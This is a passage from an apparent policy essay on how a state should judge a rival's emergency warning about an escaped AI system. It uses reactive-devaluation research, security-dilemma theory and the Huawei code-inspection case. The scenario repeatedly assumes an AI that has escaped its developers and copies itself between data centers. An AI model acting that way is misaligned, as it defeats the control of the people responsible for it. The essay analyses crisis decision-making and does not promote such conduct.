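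The pedestrians may not have been making a mistake. Gorbachev presumably wouldn't have proposed something that hurt his own country, so a person who knew little about missiles could reasonably take his name as a hint that the plan favored Moscow. The experiment measures the discount but not how much of it was excessive. Another of Ross's studies is harder to explain this way. Stanford students thought more highly of plans for the university to sell its South African investments when the plans were hypothetical than after the university had announced one, even though Stanford was not their enemy.

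Emergency AI warnings also differ from arms proposals because A's motives partly determine whether an arms treaty is good for B, but don't affect whether an escaped system is running in B's data centers. The fact that a warning comes from A is therefore a reason to examine the size and terms of the suspension request, but a much weaker reason to doubt the facts.

### From pedestrians to officials

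Research by Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, suggests that trained officials working together may do no better than pedestrians. He compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. He and three colleagues then ran three large experiments on groups, looking at reactive devaluation and two other biases that make people more hawkish. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader with the final say, and more diverse groups did no better.

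In another experiment, published in 2025, Kertzer and others found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If B's crisis committee decides in the first hour that A is bluffing, it may give later evidence too little weight.

A deadline probably makes this worse. Abbe describes research on the "need for closure," the urge to reach a judgment quickly and not reopen it, which increases when people are tired or short of time. In that research, when this need was high, American participants wanted a neutral third party to help settle a conflict, whereas Chinese participants wanted someone they already knew. An international body that Washington considers ideal for confirming a warning might therefore reassure Beijing less than a scientist whom Chinese officials have known for years. The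 participants were settling ordinary disputes, though, so the research only suggests this possibility.

People can misjudge each other's fears without being hostile. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, surveyed 839 Americans. Half rated how climate change or illegal immigration threatened them, on nine kinds of harm, and the other half guessed what people worried about the issue would say. Only the guessers who shared the worry did better than chance, and party or ideology alone did not explain the difference. If the result carries over to governments, an official who considers loss of control a remote danger will be bad at guessing why A is alarmed, and could easily settle on a motive that seems more familiar, such as holding B back.

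Some evidence indicates that the source of an argument matters less than these studies suggest. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) had people argue with an AI presented as either American or Chinese. Its supposed nationality didn't affect how persuasive it was or how often people conceded a point. Only 10 of 1,209 replies disparaged the AI or its origin. People in these conversations could judge each argument for themselves and had little to lose. B's engineers would be in a similar position if A sent a digital fingerprint they could search for, but B's leaders would not be if A sent only an assurance.

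B might also ask a language model for a neutral opinion of the warning, but the sender's name can affect the model's answer too. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models identical statements and changed only the supposed author. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at zero when the supposed author was from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person shouldn't hold that view. Newer models may behave differently, but B could easily remove A's name before asking.

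### Experiments in China and the United States

A common remedy for excessive suspicion is to imagine the other side's point of view. In 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, the two countries whose publics matter most here. They asked people in each country about the other and prompted some of them to take the other country's perspective. They wanted to know how prone people are to the thinking behind the security dilemma, which Yoder and Haynes describe as a situation where states with benign intentions come into conflict because of misplaced distrust.

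Both publics showed signs of this thinking, the Chinese respondents more so. Taking the other side's perspective changed what people wanted their government to do, but often made them favor escalation. Perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals, according to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Landau-Wells explains that the effect depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary, so the same action could lead them to escalate or back down.

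An official in B who imagines being in A's position may conclude that A is frightened and means what it says. But one who already thinks A wants to dominate AI will imagine a government with every reason to lie, and will come out of the same exercise more confident that the warning is a trick.

Quek and Mark Bell tried other reminders in surveys in 2020 and 2023, including the two countries' economic ties and how each side's fear feeds the other's, but these didn't easily reduce the sense of threat. Abbe therefore recommends seeking out information that could prove an assumption wrong instead of relying on imagination. For B, that would mean searching the data centers before debating A's character.

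The surveys by Kertzer, Quek and their colleagues measured public opinion about foreign policy in general, and none of the participants had to respond to an emergency.

### The selection problem

We remember Stalin's dismissal of Britain's warning because Germany attacked. If it hadn't, few people would know about the warning. Suppose rivals send a government 100 warnings, 20 of them true, and it dismisses them all. Historians will write about the 20, and their readers may conclude that suspicion is foolish, though the government was right 80 times. Nobody has published a full list of warnings between rivals, so we don't know what proportion were true.

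Any argument from famous cases relies on an unrepresentative sample, which is a serious problem for both the case for suspicion and the case against it.

The researchers chose the content and varied only the source, so the experiments avoid the problem, but they can't show how large the discount should have been. Some of the other 80 warnings will have been false because the sender was mistaken, and others because the plotters gave up or moved to another target. A record of false alarms would justify doubting the sender's accuracy, but it would justify suspecting a trick only if many of the alarms were lies. A government that is right 80 times out of 100 may still have a bad policy if the other 20 cases do it enough harm.

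### Warnings that governments acted on

Accepted warnings are easy to overlook because foiled attacks get less attention than successful ones. In December 2017, Putin called President Trump to thank him for information from the CIA. The Kremlin said the information had helped Russia stop a group planning attacks in St. Petersburg, including one on the Kazan Cathedral. Relations were poor at the time, and American investigators were looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Putin thanked Trump again in December 2019 for a tip about attacks planned in the same city over the New Year. The synagogue warning of March 2024, if the account of it is correct, would be a third accepted warning, given while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia.

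In March 2011, Russia's security service, the FSB, told the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston, had become a radical Islamist. Agents interviewed him and found no link to terrorism. They asked the FSB for more information, got no useful answer and closed the inquiry. In April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Because the FBI had taken the warning seriously enough to investigate, more trust in the FSB might not have helped, though more detail from it might have.

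These cases count against the strongest version of the view, that governments reject whatever a rival tells them, and against the idea that a government must trust a rival before it can act on a warning. Russia used American tips when its own police could investigate them and it could act quietly.

### What acting on a warning costs

A terrorism tip asks for much less than a suspension request.

| Warning | What acting on it involved | What else the sender might gain |
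|---|---|---|
| Britain to the Soviet Union, 1941 | Putting the army on alert, at the risk of provoking Germany | A powerful ally |
| United States to Iran, January 2024 | More security at a ceremony, or cancelling it | Very little |
| United States to Russia, March 2024 | Guarding venues and looking for members of a known group | Very little, apart from any embarrassment caused by a public alert |
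| A to B, hypothetical | Suspending data centers for 72 hours | A small lead, a view of how B shuts down, and a period of weaker defenses |

If Russia had guarded Crocus City Hall for two weeks and no attack had come, it would have lost some police time. The CIA would have learned almost nothing and gained no advantage over Russia. A government can act on many false tips of this kind without much harm, so its willingness to accept them is poor evidence that it would switch off its data centers on a rival's warning. Because acting on a terrorism tip risks so little, dismissing one is harder to defend than dismissing a suspension request.

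The 1941 warning is the closest match to A's message. Britain had a strong interest in being believed, and Stalin thought that acting on a false warning could bring disaster. He could have taken smaller precautions than full mobilization, such as camouflaging airfields and moving aircraft away from the border, but he held back even from many of these, partly because he feared that Germany would notice them and take offense.

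B can also take precautions that cause little disruption. Its engineers can search for the files A describes, save the state of every training run, move hospitals and other essential services to unaffected sites, and take one suspect building offline. If the search found something, most of these steps would make a later suspension faster and less disruptive. B has no reason to fear, as Stalin did, that its preparations would provoke the other side, because A is asking for them.

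## The view that rivalry itself produces the suspicion

Even if A's warning is honest and has no other purpose, and B's officials have no psychological bias against A, they might still refuse to switch anything off. They know that A could be lying and that no higher authority will protect B if they guess wrong. On this view, replacing both governments with more honest ones would not remove the suspicion, because the new leaders would be in the same position.

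Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state that takes steps for its own safety can make other states less safe, even if none of them intends harm.

### Fear without malice

The political scientist John Herz gave the security dilemma its name. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) begins with groups that live side by side without a common authority over them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. None ever feels entirely safe, so the competition continues even if no group is greedy.

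The British historian Herbert Butterfield had a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observes that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterward, historians often find that each side was half right, one perhaps too willful and the other too proud. He thought a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful can't fully grasp the fear it causes in others. Herz was more hopeful than Butterfield, who, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion.

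An honest A could easily make the mistake Butterfield described. Its officials know how frightened they are of the escaped system and may think of their warning as a favor. If B hesitates, they may conclude that B has something to hide. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." He was so sure of NATO's peaceful purpose that he treated objections to the treaty as a sign of guilt.

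### Why B might refuse a deal it wants

Jervis uses Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to show how fear can prevent cooperation that everyone wants. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit himself. Admitting his doubts makes matters worse, because the others then expect him to leave.

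A and B may both want the escaped system gone and prefer cooperation to anything they could gain by cheating, but whether B cooperates still depends heavily on what it would lose if A cheated. Jervis considers this the main force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait and see what they do. Similarly, B can take a chance on A's warning if it has plenty of spare computing capacity, but it needs to be much more certain if its hospitals, defenses and most advanced AI project all depend on the sites on A's list.

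Jervis suggests splitting one large transaction into several small ones, so that each side can check the other's behavior before risking more. B could suspend one site for six hours, see whether A tries to exploit the outage, then move to the next. But this would give an escaped system time to copy itself from the sites still running to those B had just cleaned.

A could also reduce B's loss. Jervis discusses a proposal from the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make more of them stay, since they would no longer need to leave before everyone else did. A could similarly offer B replacement computing power for the 72 hours. B would still have to believe the offer, so A would do better to provide some of the capacity in advance.

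Officials can also overlook an option that would suit both sides. In 1903, a British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared the possible results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. Jervis points out that it never mentioned that neither might build. B's officials could make the same mistake if they never ask about a joint suspension, though they would have trouble verifying A's part of it.

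### Jervis's four combinations

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two factors. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether states can distinguish preparations for attack from preparations for defense. A line of forts, for example, threatens a neighbor much less than an army of tanks does, because forts can't be used to invade. The two factors give four combinations.

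| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | There is still a dilemma, but peaceful states can often all be reasonably safe |
| **Attack and defense look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression remains possible | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without threatening others, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build |

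Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to the combination in the upper right. Europe before 1914 came closer to the upper left, at least in its leaders' minds, because they expected a short war that the first to attack would win. Trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and governments that knew this could have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading. The leaders' belief made the crisis more dangerous even though it was false.

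A suspension request belongs in the top row. Switching off B's data centers protects A, B and everyone else if an escaped system is running in them, but disarms B for three days if there is no such system. B's engineers would follow the same steps in both cases, so B can't tell from the shutdown itself whether it is a safety measure or part of an attack.

A could make its request easier to interpret by asking for things that would be of little use to an attacker. For example, a search for a particular file protects B and leaves its data centers and monitoring tools running.

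But Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, caution against judging any measure in isolation. A shield looks defensive, but it can also help someone attack with a sword. Chinese and Russian planners have feared that American missile defenses could support an American first strike by stopping the few missiles that survived it. Similarly, A could ask B for a harmless search and attack while B's engineers were busy with it, though B would still be much better able to respond than during a full suspension.

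It's harder to say whether the request belongs in the column where attack has the advantage or the one where defense does. If AI can soon speed up its own development as much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a state that gets slightly ahead might become impossible to stop, which would favor attack. Lindsay's argument that serious cyberattacks are difficult favors defense, and so does the small share of a year's computing power that B would lose in 72 hours, so the evidence that attackers have a large advantage is weak. But A and B could still end up in the most dangerous combination because their leaders believe they are in it, as happened in 1914.

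### The value of being ahead

Some of AI's benefits don't depend on what rivals have. If B uses its data centers to design medicines, a three-day suspension delays that work by three days, and A gains nothing from the delay. But if B values its data centers mainly for giving it a lead over A, or for keeping A's lead small, the same suspension helps A.

Governments have had this argument about other technologies. Before the United States built the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough that the Soviet Union could safely be allowed to build one first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain." At the 1930 London naval conference, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, but the United States would agree to only 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would let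 the Americans attack.

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) explains why some of these disputes have no solution. If each of two states feels safe only when its army is larger than the other's, they can't both feel safe, even if both sincerely want peace.

American and Chinese officials often talk about AI in this way, as in Trump's remark about winning the race and China's objections to staying in second place. Such talk doesn't show that a small lead would be decisive.

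The same data centers can serve both purposes, so it is hard to say how much of their value comes from being ahead. The answer probably depends on how close a government thinks it is to superintelligence. If it expects the race to last for decades, losing three days of computing time matters little, but if it expects a result within months, it will not want to lose even one. More capable systems are also more likely to be able to escape, so B may be least willing to act on a warning when warnings are most likely to be true.

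### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, an American cybersecurity scholar, applied the security dilemma to hacking in his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that governments have defensive reasons to break into each other's networks. This lets a government learn which tools a rival is developing and whom it plans to attack, and prepare its defenses. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe one such operation, in which the National Security Agency broke into the computers of Chinese hackers to find out what they were doing.

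Governments that want the option of a cyberattack have to break into a rival's networks early, because finding a way into a well-defended network and learning how it works can take months. They may do this only as a precaution. But a rival that discovers the intruder sees someone who has access to its network and knows its layout. Both a saboteur and a spy who only wants early warning need that access, and the spy could turn to sabotage later without breaking in again. The rival therefore has good reason to assume the intruder is planning sabotage, and it may break into the first government's networks in response.

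Jervis described a similar case involving submarines. A state that wants to know whether its missile submarines are safe has to study how an enemy might find them. The same research could help it find the enemy's missile submarines, which the enemy relies on to deter an attack.

A vague warning from A gives B little reason to act. A warning that names the machines and describes a fault in their software is much more useful, but it also suggests that A has been inside B's data centers. B's engineers could confirm every detail and become more afraid of A as a result, because they would have learned that a rival could reach their most sensitive machines and perhaps could have put the escaped system there.

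B shouldn't treat this inference as certain, because A could have learned the details elsewhere. If the system escaped from one of A's own labs, A may have records of the addresses it contacted. A might also have been watching a third party. According to Dutch press reports, Dutch intelligence broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched from there as the group attacked the US State Department, and warned the Americans. The Dutch were allies, so the Americans had less reason to worry about what else the Dutch could do.

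Even if A did break in, that isn't evidence that the warning is false. B can both remove the escaped system and close the hole A used. Closing the hole might be easier with A's help.

### Kydd's model of trust

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd works out how much trust a state needs before it cooperates. He defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's cooperation. Some states have that preference and others don't, and each state knows its own preference but can only estimate the other's.

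In a simplified version, B has to choose between cooperating and holding back. Let *t* be the probability that A is trustworthy and will cooperate too. If it is, B gains *G* by cooperating instead of holding back. If A is an exploiter, B loses *L* by cooperating. B does better on average by cooperating if:

*t* × *G* > (1 − *t*) × *L*

which is the same as:

*t* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

The right-hand side is the minimum trust B needs. If B would lose nine times as much from being exploited as it would gain from cooperating, it must be more than 90 percent confident in A. Two peaceful states can therefore reason correctly, each think the other is probably peaceful, and still not be confident enough to cooperate.

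B can become more confident if A takes a costly step. B should update its estimate by asking how likely each type of state would be to take that step:

New odds that A is trustworthy = old odds × (chance that a trustworthy state would do this ÷ chance that an exploiter would)

If trustworthy states and exploiters are equally likely to take a step, seeing A take it doesn't change the odds that A is trustworthy. A's assurances do little good because an exploiter can easily offer the same ones. An effective step has to demand a sacrifice that most exploiters wouldn't make, but not be so risky that a trustworthy state would refuse to take it.

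Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more missiles than the United States would. The following year, he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. An expansionist leader would have been reluctant to give up so much military power, so these steps helped persuade many Americans that Soviet aims had changed. Dulles had dismissed the larger cut in 1956 because he thought that a hostile Soviet Union might make it too.

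A could take such a step by telling B how it found the fault, including any secret route into B's network, which B could then close. A would lose a means of attack if it planned to strike during the suspension, but a source of intelligence if it only wanted the escaped system gone. Disclosure would be fairly good evidence of honesty, but not proof, because A could reveal one route and keep another.

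Kydd's model covers only A's motives. Even if B trusted A, it would still have to search its machines, because a trustworthy government can be wrong about the escaped system.

Kydd is less inclined than Butterfield to blame misunderstanding for lasting conflicts. He argues that states will usually reach correct beliefs about each other if they keep learning from each other's steps that require sacrifice. If two rivals still distrust each other after decades, that is some evidence that at least one of them is untrustworthy.

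### The objection that the fear is correct

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, went further in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*. He asked why states that want only to survive would feel threatened. If every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, they would have nothing to fear. In his view, the danger comes from states that want more than security, as Nazi Germany did. Their neighbors are right to fear them, so the conflict isn't a misunderstanding.

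In a 2001 passage quoted by Booth and Wheeler, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues that great powers compete to dominate the international system even if they want only to be safe, because dominance protects them better than anything else. He calls this "genuinely tragic" because nobody planned it, but he doesn't mean that states have misread each other. If he is right, B should expect A to seek dominance even if A's leaders are decent people who fear for their country's safety.

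Barry Posen similarly wrote that states facing uncertainty "must assume the worst because the worst is possible." B could follow this advice and refuse every suspension request.

Mearsheimer's argument mainly gives B more reason to suspect that the sender is opportunistic. B could accept his whole theory and still believe the warning, since an escaped AI system would threaten A's dominance along with everything else.

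### The replies

Charles Glaser, who has defended the idea of the security dilemma since the 1990s, answers Schweller that states can't see each other's motives. Even if every state wanted only security, none could be sure that the others did, so each would still have reason to be afraid. The existence of some greedy states makes this worse, because peaceful states have to consider whether any given rival is greedy.

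Glaser answers pessimists such as Mearsheimer that competing is also risky. A state that builds up its forces may lose the arms race, or may frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous. A state that cares only about its own safety will therefore sometimes do better by cooperating. Posen's rule has a similar weakness when B applies it to a warning. The worst case could be that A is about to attack, or that an escaped AI system really is spreading through B's data centers, and B can't prepare for both by refusing to act.

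Booth and Wheeler accept that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, but they deny that all states must therefore be equally afraid. Members of the European Union can't be certain about each other's future governments, yet they have stopped aiming weapons at each other, and war between them has become practically unthinkable. Booth and Wheeler also credit Gorbachev with understanding how threatening Soviet forces looked to the West and offering to remove the most threatening ones. They call this ability to recognize the fear one causes "security dilemma sensibility."

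These examples are good evidence that rivals can sometimes escape their mutual fear, but they are less encouraging for A and B. Western Europeans had decades to build their institutions, and Gorbachev spent years persuading Americans, but a government that starts trying to reassure its rival after an AI system escapes has 72 hours. In 2008, Booth and Wheeler considered China and the United States likely to develop this kind of mistrust. They quoted two analysts who thought China could do nothing to convince the most pessimistic Americans that its space technology had no military purpose.

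### Telling fear from ambition

Jervis asked what evidence would show that the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, leaders on both sides should have been preoccupied with defense, regretted the conflict, and welcomed ways to stabilize the situation. They should have expanded only if they thought their safety required it. If one side mainly wanted to dominate, concessions would have encouraged it to ask for more.

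He warns that behavior alone rarely settles the question, because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts. Scholars need to see what leaders told each other in private, and even then the answer can depend on how far back they trace a leader's reasons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev apparently put missiles in Cuba partly to increase his pressure on West Berlin, which looks like ambition. But he wanted that pressure partly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to protect the communist government in East Germany, which looks more like fear.

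Jervis found elements of a security dilemma in the Cold War, particularly in the arms race. But he doubted that any reasonable American policy could have reassured Stalin, who expected hostility from capitalist countries and needed foreign enemies to justify his power at home. Mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state can also be disastrous, as it was when Britain tried to satisfy Hitler's supposedly limited grievances.

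B can't read A's private records during a crisis, but it can offer to isolate the suspected machines, search them and show the results to a scientist whom both governments know, then see how A responds. If A mainly fears the escaped system, it should be interested in any plan that would stop the system, even one that gives A no advantage. If A wants an advantage, it will probably insist on the original suspension without explaining why the alternative would fail.

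Even if A is honest, it might reject the offer because it thinks the system has spread too far. B should therefore give more weight to A's reasons, and to whether B's engineers can check them, than to the refusal. It would also help B to know whether A has ever shut down its own data centers for the same kind of incident, because a government that has done so is less likely to have invented the need for a shutdown.

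Even perfect evidence would not always settle whether a warning was a pretext. Jervis concluded that American leaders in the Cold War were mostly defensive but thought they could be safe only by reducing Soviet power. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, because removing the misunderstandings would not have ended the conflict. If B could read A's records, it might find that A's leaders sincerely feared the escaped system and also hoped the shutdown would set B back, because they didn't feel safe unless they were ahead.

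## Huawei: judging a security warning that also serves the sender's interests

American officials had mixed motives of this kind when they warned other countries about Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and internet networks. They said China could use the equipment to spy on Huawei's customers or disrupt their networks. The United States also stood to gain if one of China's most successful technology companies lost business. British engineers spent years inspecting Huawei's code, so we can compare the American warning with evidence from a third country.

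### The American case and the Chinese reply

In October 2012, the US House Intelligence Committee reported on its nearly yearlong investigation of Huawei and a smaller Chinese company, ZTE. The committee advised the government to keep their equipment out of sensitive systems and urged American companies to buy from other suppliers. It complained that neither company had properly explained its ties to the Chinese state. It also argued that Chinese law would oblige them to cooperate if Beijing wanted to use their equipment for spying. The public version of the report contained no proof that Huawei had installed a backdoor.

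The legal argument became stronger in 2017, when China's National Intelligence Law required organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei has said the law doesn't oblige it to install backdoors and that it would refuse to do so. The law is evidence that Beijing could demand such help from Huawei, but not that it has done so.

Huawei told the committee it had to suspect that the report's only purpose was to impede competition and keep Chinese companies out of the American market. In a statement reprinted by Converge Digest, ZTE objected that the committee had looked at where sellers were based instead of how secure their equipment was. It said Western companies and their Chinese manufacturing partners supplied most of the equipment in American networks. ZTE had a point about Chinese manufacturing, but a company that sells network equipment usually also updates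 its software, and a ban on Chinese sellers would at least remove that route into the network. Chinese officials also rejected the report, according to *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims* (Burt, 2012).

Some Americans thought the warning was both valid and open to abuse. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Scissors and Bucci (2012) said in *China Cyber Threat* that Congress should take important parts of the report seriously but must not use it as "an excuse for protectionism."

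American companies had few direct sales to gain from keeping Huawei out of 5G, the generation of mobile networks that countries began building around 2019, because Huawei's main competitors were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. This weakens the charge of protectionism. But in February 2020, the American attorney general, William Barr, suggested that the United States and its allies could take a controlling stake in one or both companies, so at least some officials saw an industrial contest as well as a security problem.

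### The American intrusion into Huawei

In March 2014, newspapers reported that the Snowden documents also described Shotgiant, an operation in which the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Huawei's network. By 2010, the agency had reached servers at the company's headquarters in Shenzhen, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks*. The NSA read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and copied the source code of some products.

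One aim of the NSA's operation was to find links between Huawei and the Chinese army, New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported. Another was to learn how to break into equipment that Huawei had sold to other countries, so that the agency could spy through those countries' networks and, if the president ordered it, attack them. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) quotes an NSA document: "We want to make sure that we know how to exploit these products."

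The operation is good evidence that American fears were sincere. *How the NSA Deals with a Threat to Its Backbone Hegemony* (emptywheel, 2014) quotes NSA staff's concern that Huawei's "widespread infrastructure" would help China intercept communications. They wrote this in secret for colleagues, not to persuade a foreign government.

But the same documents gave other countries a reason to distrust the United States, which was doing to Huawei's customers what it warned them China might do. The warning could still be true, and if anything the American operation showed that this kind of spying was feasible. An agency that exploits network equipment knows how useful the maker's help would be to a rival, though it may also assume too readily that the rival behaves as it does. Countries choosing a supplier learned that buying American equipment could expose them to American spying instead.

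The NSA had Huawei's emails and source code, yet American officials never published proof of a deliberate backdoor. Intelligence agencies often keep such findings secret to protect their sources, so the lack of published proof is only weak evidence that there was no backdoor. Still, the US government spent years trying to persuade skeptical allies, which gave it a strong reason to use any proof it could release. In February 2020, American officials claimed that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through access points intended for the police, but they published no technical evidence, and Huawei denied the claim.

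### What the British inspectors found

Britain had let Huawei into its networks years before most of these events and had set up a center to check the equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. The center's staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The head of the NCSC chaired the board that supervised the center, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

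The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) is the most detailed public account of the center's work. In 2018, the center had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and software that crashed when it received a badly formed message.

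In one product, the software that runs a 4G base station, inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used package for encrypting connections. The copies were of four different versions, though a company should keep just one, up to date. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's own rules told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in a computer's memory. In some places, a programmer had redefined the safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe function. A reviewer who searched for the safe name would find it and might not check further. The board thought developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it."

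The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. But the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei repeated that view in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). It had also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with fixing individual faults during 2020 but found no overall improvement in quality.

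These findings are more credible than either government's claims. Britain had an expensive stake in Huawei equipment and little to gain from finding fault with it. The board adopted its 2019 report unanimously, so the Huawei executive on the board agreed to criticism that damaged the company. The findings partly support the American warning, because the equipment was risky. But careless programming helps criminals and every country's spies, including the NSA, and isn't evidence of a Chinese plan.

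They also reveal little about how Huawei compared with its competitors. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have scrutinized Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. Inspectors who gave Ericsson or Nokia the same attention would have found some faults too, though perhaps fewer.

### Why inspection could not settle the question of intent

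Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The inspectors read Huawei's source code in Banbury, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To confirm that those binaries matched the code they had read, the inspectors had to build the product from that code themselves and check that their binary was equivalent to Huawei's.

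The inspectors mostly failed to reproduce Huawei's software from its source code because the build process was too disorderly. It relied on outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code, and on computers that still held files from earlier builds. By the 2019 report, the inspectors had a repeatable build of just one product, and no British operator could use that version. They therefore couldn't be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

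Even a perfect match would not have shown whether a flaw was deliberate. A programmer who wanted to let spies in could leave out a single check on the length of a message, and the result would look like any other mistake. An inspector could hardly pick out one deliberate flaw among several hundred vulnerabilities. China would also not need to plant one, since its hackers could exploit the accidental ones. The NCSC's statement about state interference was a judgment about the most likely cause of the defects, and it did not prove that nobody had ever added a flaw deliberately.

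Inspection also can't reveal what Beijing might order later. Huawei could deliver harmless equipment and send a harmful update years afterward, which is the same worry China has about Nvidia's chips. The NCSC's (2020) advice to network operators therefore listed reasons beyond poor engineering for treating Huawei as a high-risk supplier, including China's National Intelligence Law and the NCSC's assessment that the Chinese state had carried out cyberattacks on Britain and would continue to do so.

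After an emergency AI warning, State B's engineers would have an easier task than the British inspectors did, because they would be looking for something on their own machines. The inspectors could answer many questions of that kind, but they could not determine what Huawei and the Chinese government intended.

### Britain's two decisions in 2020

Washington wanted Britain to exclude Huawei from 5G altogether, but Britain refused in January 2020. The NCSC advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of the network, which controls calls and data, and to limit them elsewhere. At most 35 percent of 5G base stations, and of the traffic through them, could depend on such a supplier.

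The cap balanced two dangers. More Huawei equipment would give China more opportunities, but a total ban would leave operators with so few suppliers that a fault or failure at one could affect much of the country. Britain accepted part of the American warning but chose a smaller measure than the Americans wanted.

On May 15, 2020, the United States barred companies anywhere in the world from using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs unless they had a license. Almost every chip factory uses such technology. The NCSC expected Huawei to respond in one of two ways. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, but the NCSC doubted that it could do this safely, given its record. Or it could develop its own chipmaking tools, which would normally take decades and would mean its equipment was built with tools that no outsider had tested.

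The American sanctions against Huawei as an untrustworthy supplier also stopped an ally, Britain, from checking the company's products. The evaluation center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the sanctions list, so Huawei could no longer send the center the affected equipment, designs or code. Huawei later transferred the center to a separate company to get around the problem.

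In May, a reporter asked whether the NCSC's review of the sanctions concerned security or supply, and a spokesperson answered, "A bit of both" (Fortune, 2020). On July 14, the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*).

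The dangers behind this decision had different origins.

| Danger | Did it exist before the sanctions of May 2020? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written software that attackers could exploit | Yes | Huawei's engineering |
| An order from Beijing to spy or disrupt | Yes, as a possibility | Chinese law and the conduct of the Chinese state |
| Shortage of new equipment and replacements | Slightly, because of milder sanctions in 2019 | American sanctions |
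| Redesigned products that nobody could vouch for | Slightly, for the same reason | American sanctions and Huawei's engineering |
| Inspectors cut off from designs and code | No | American sanctions |

In January, the NCSC knew about the first two and considered them manageable under the cap. The sanctions explain the ban on new purchases better than they explain the order to remove equipment already in use. The NCSC was still willing to oversee that equipment, although it worried about replacements and about future sanctions on repairs.

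Politics probably explains some of the difference. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, saw the ban as a surrender to pressure from the United States and from members of the governing Conservative Party. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against the government to demand a ban. Ministers estimated that the ban would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

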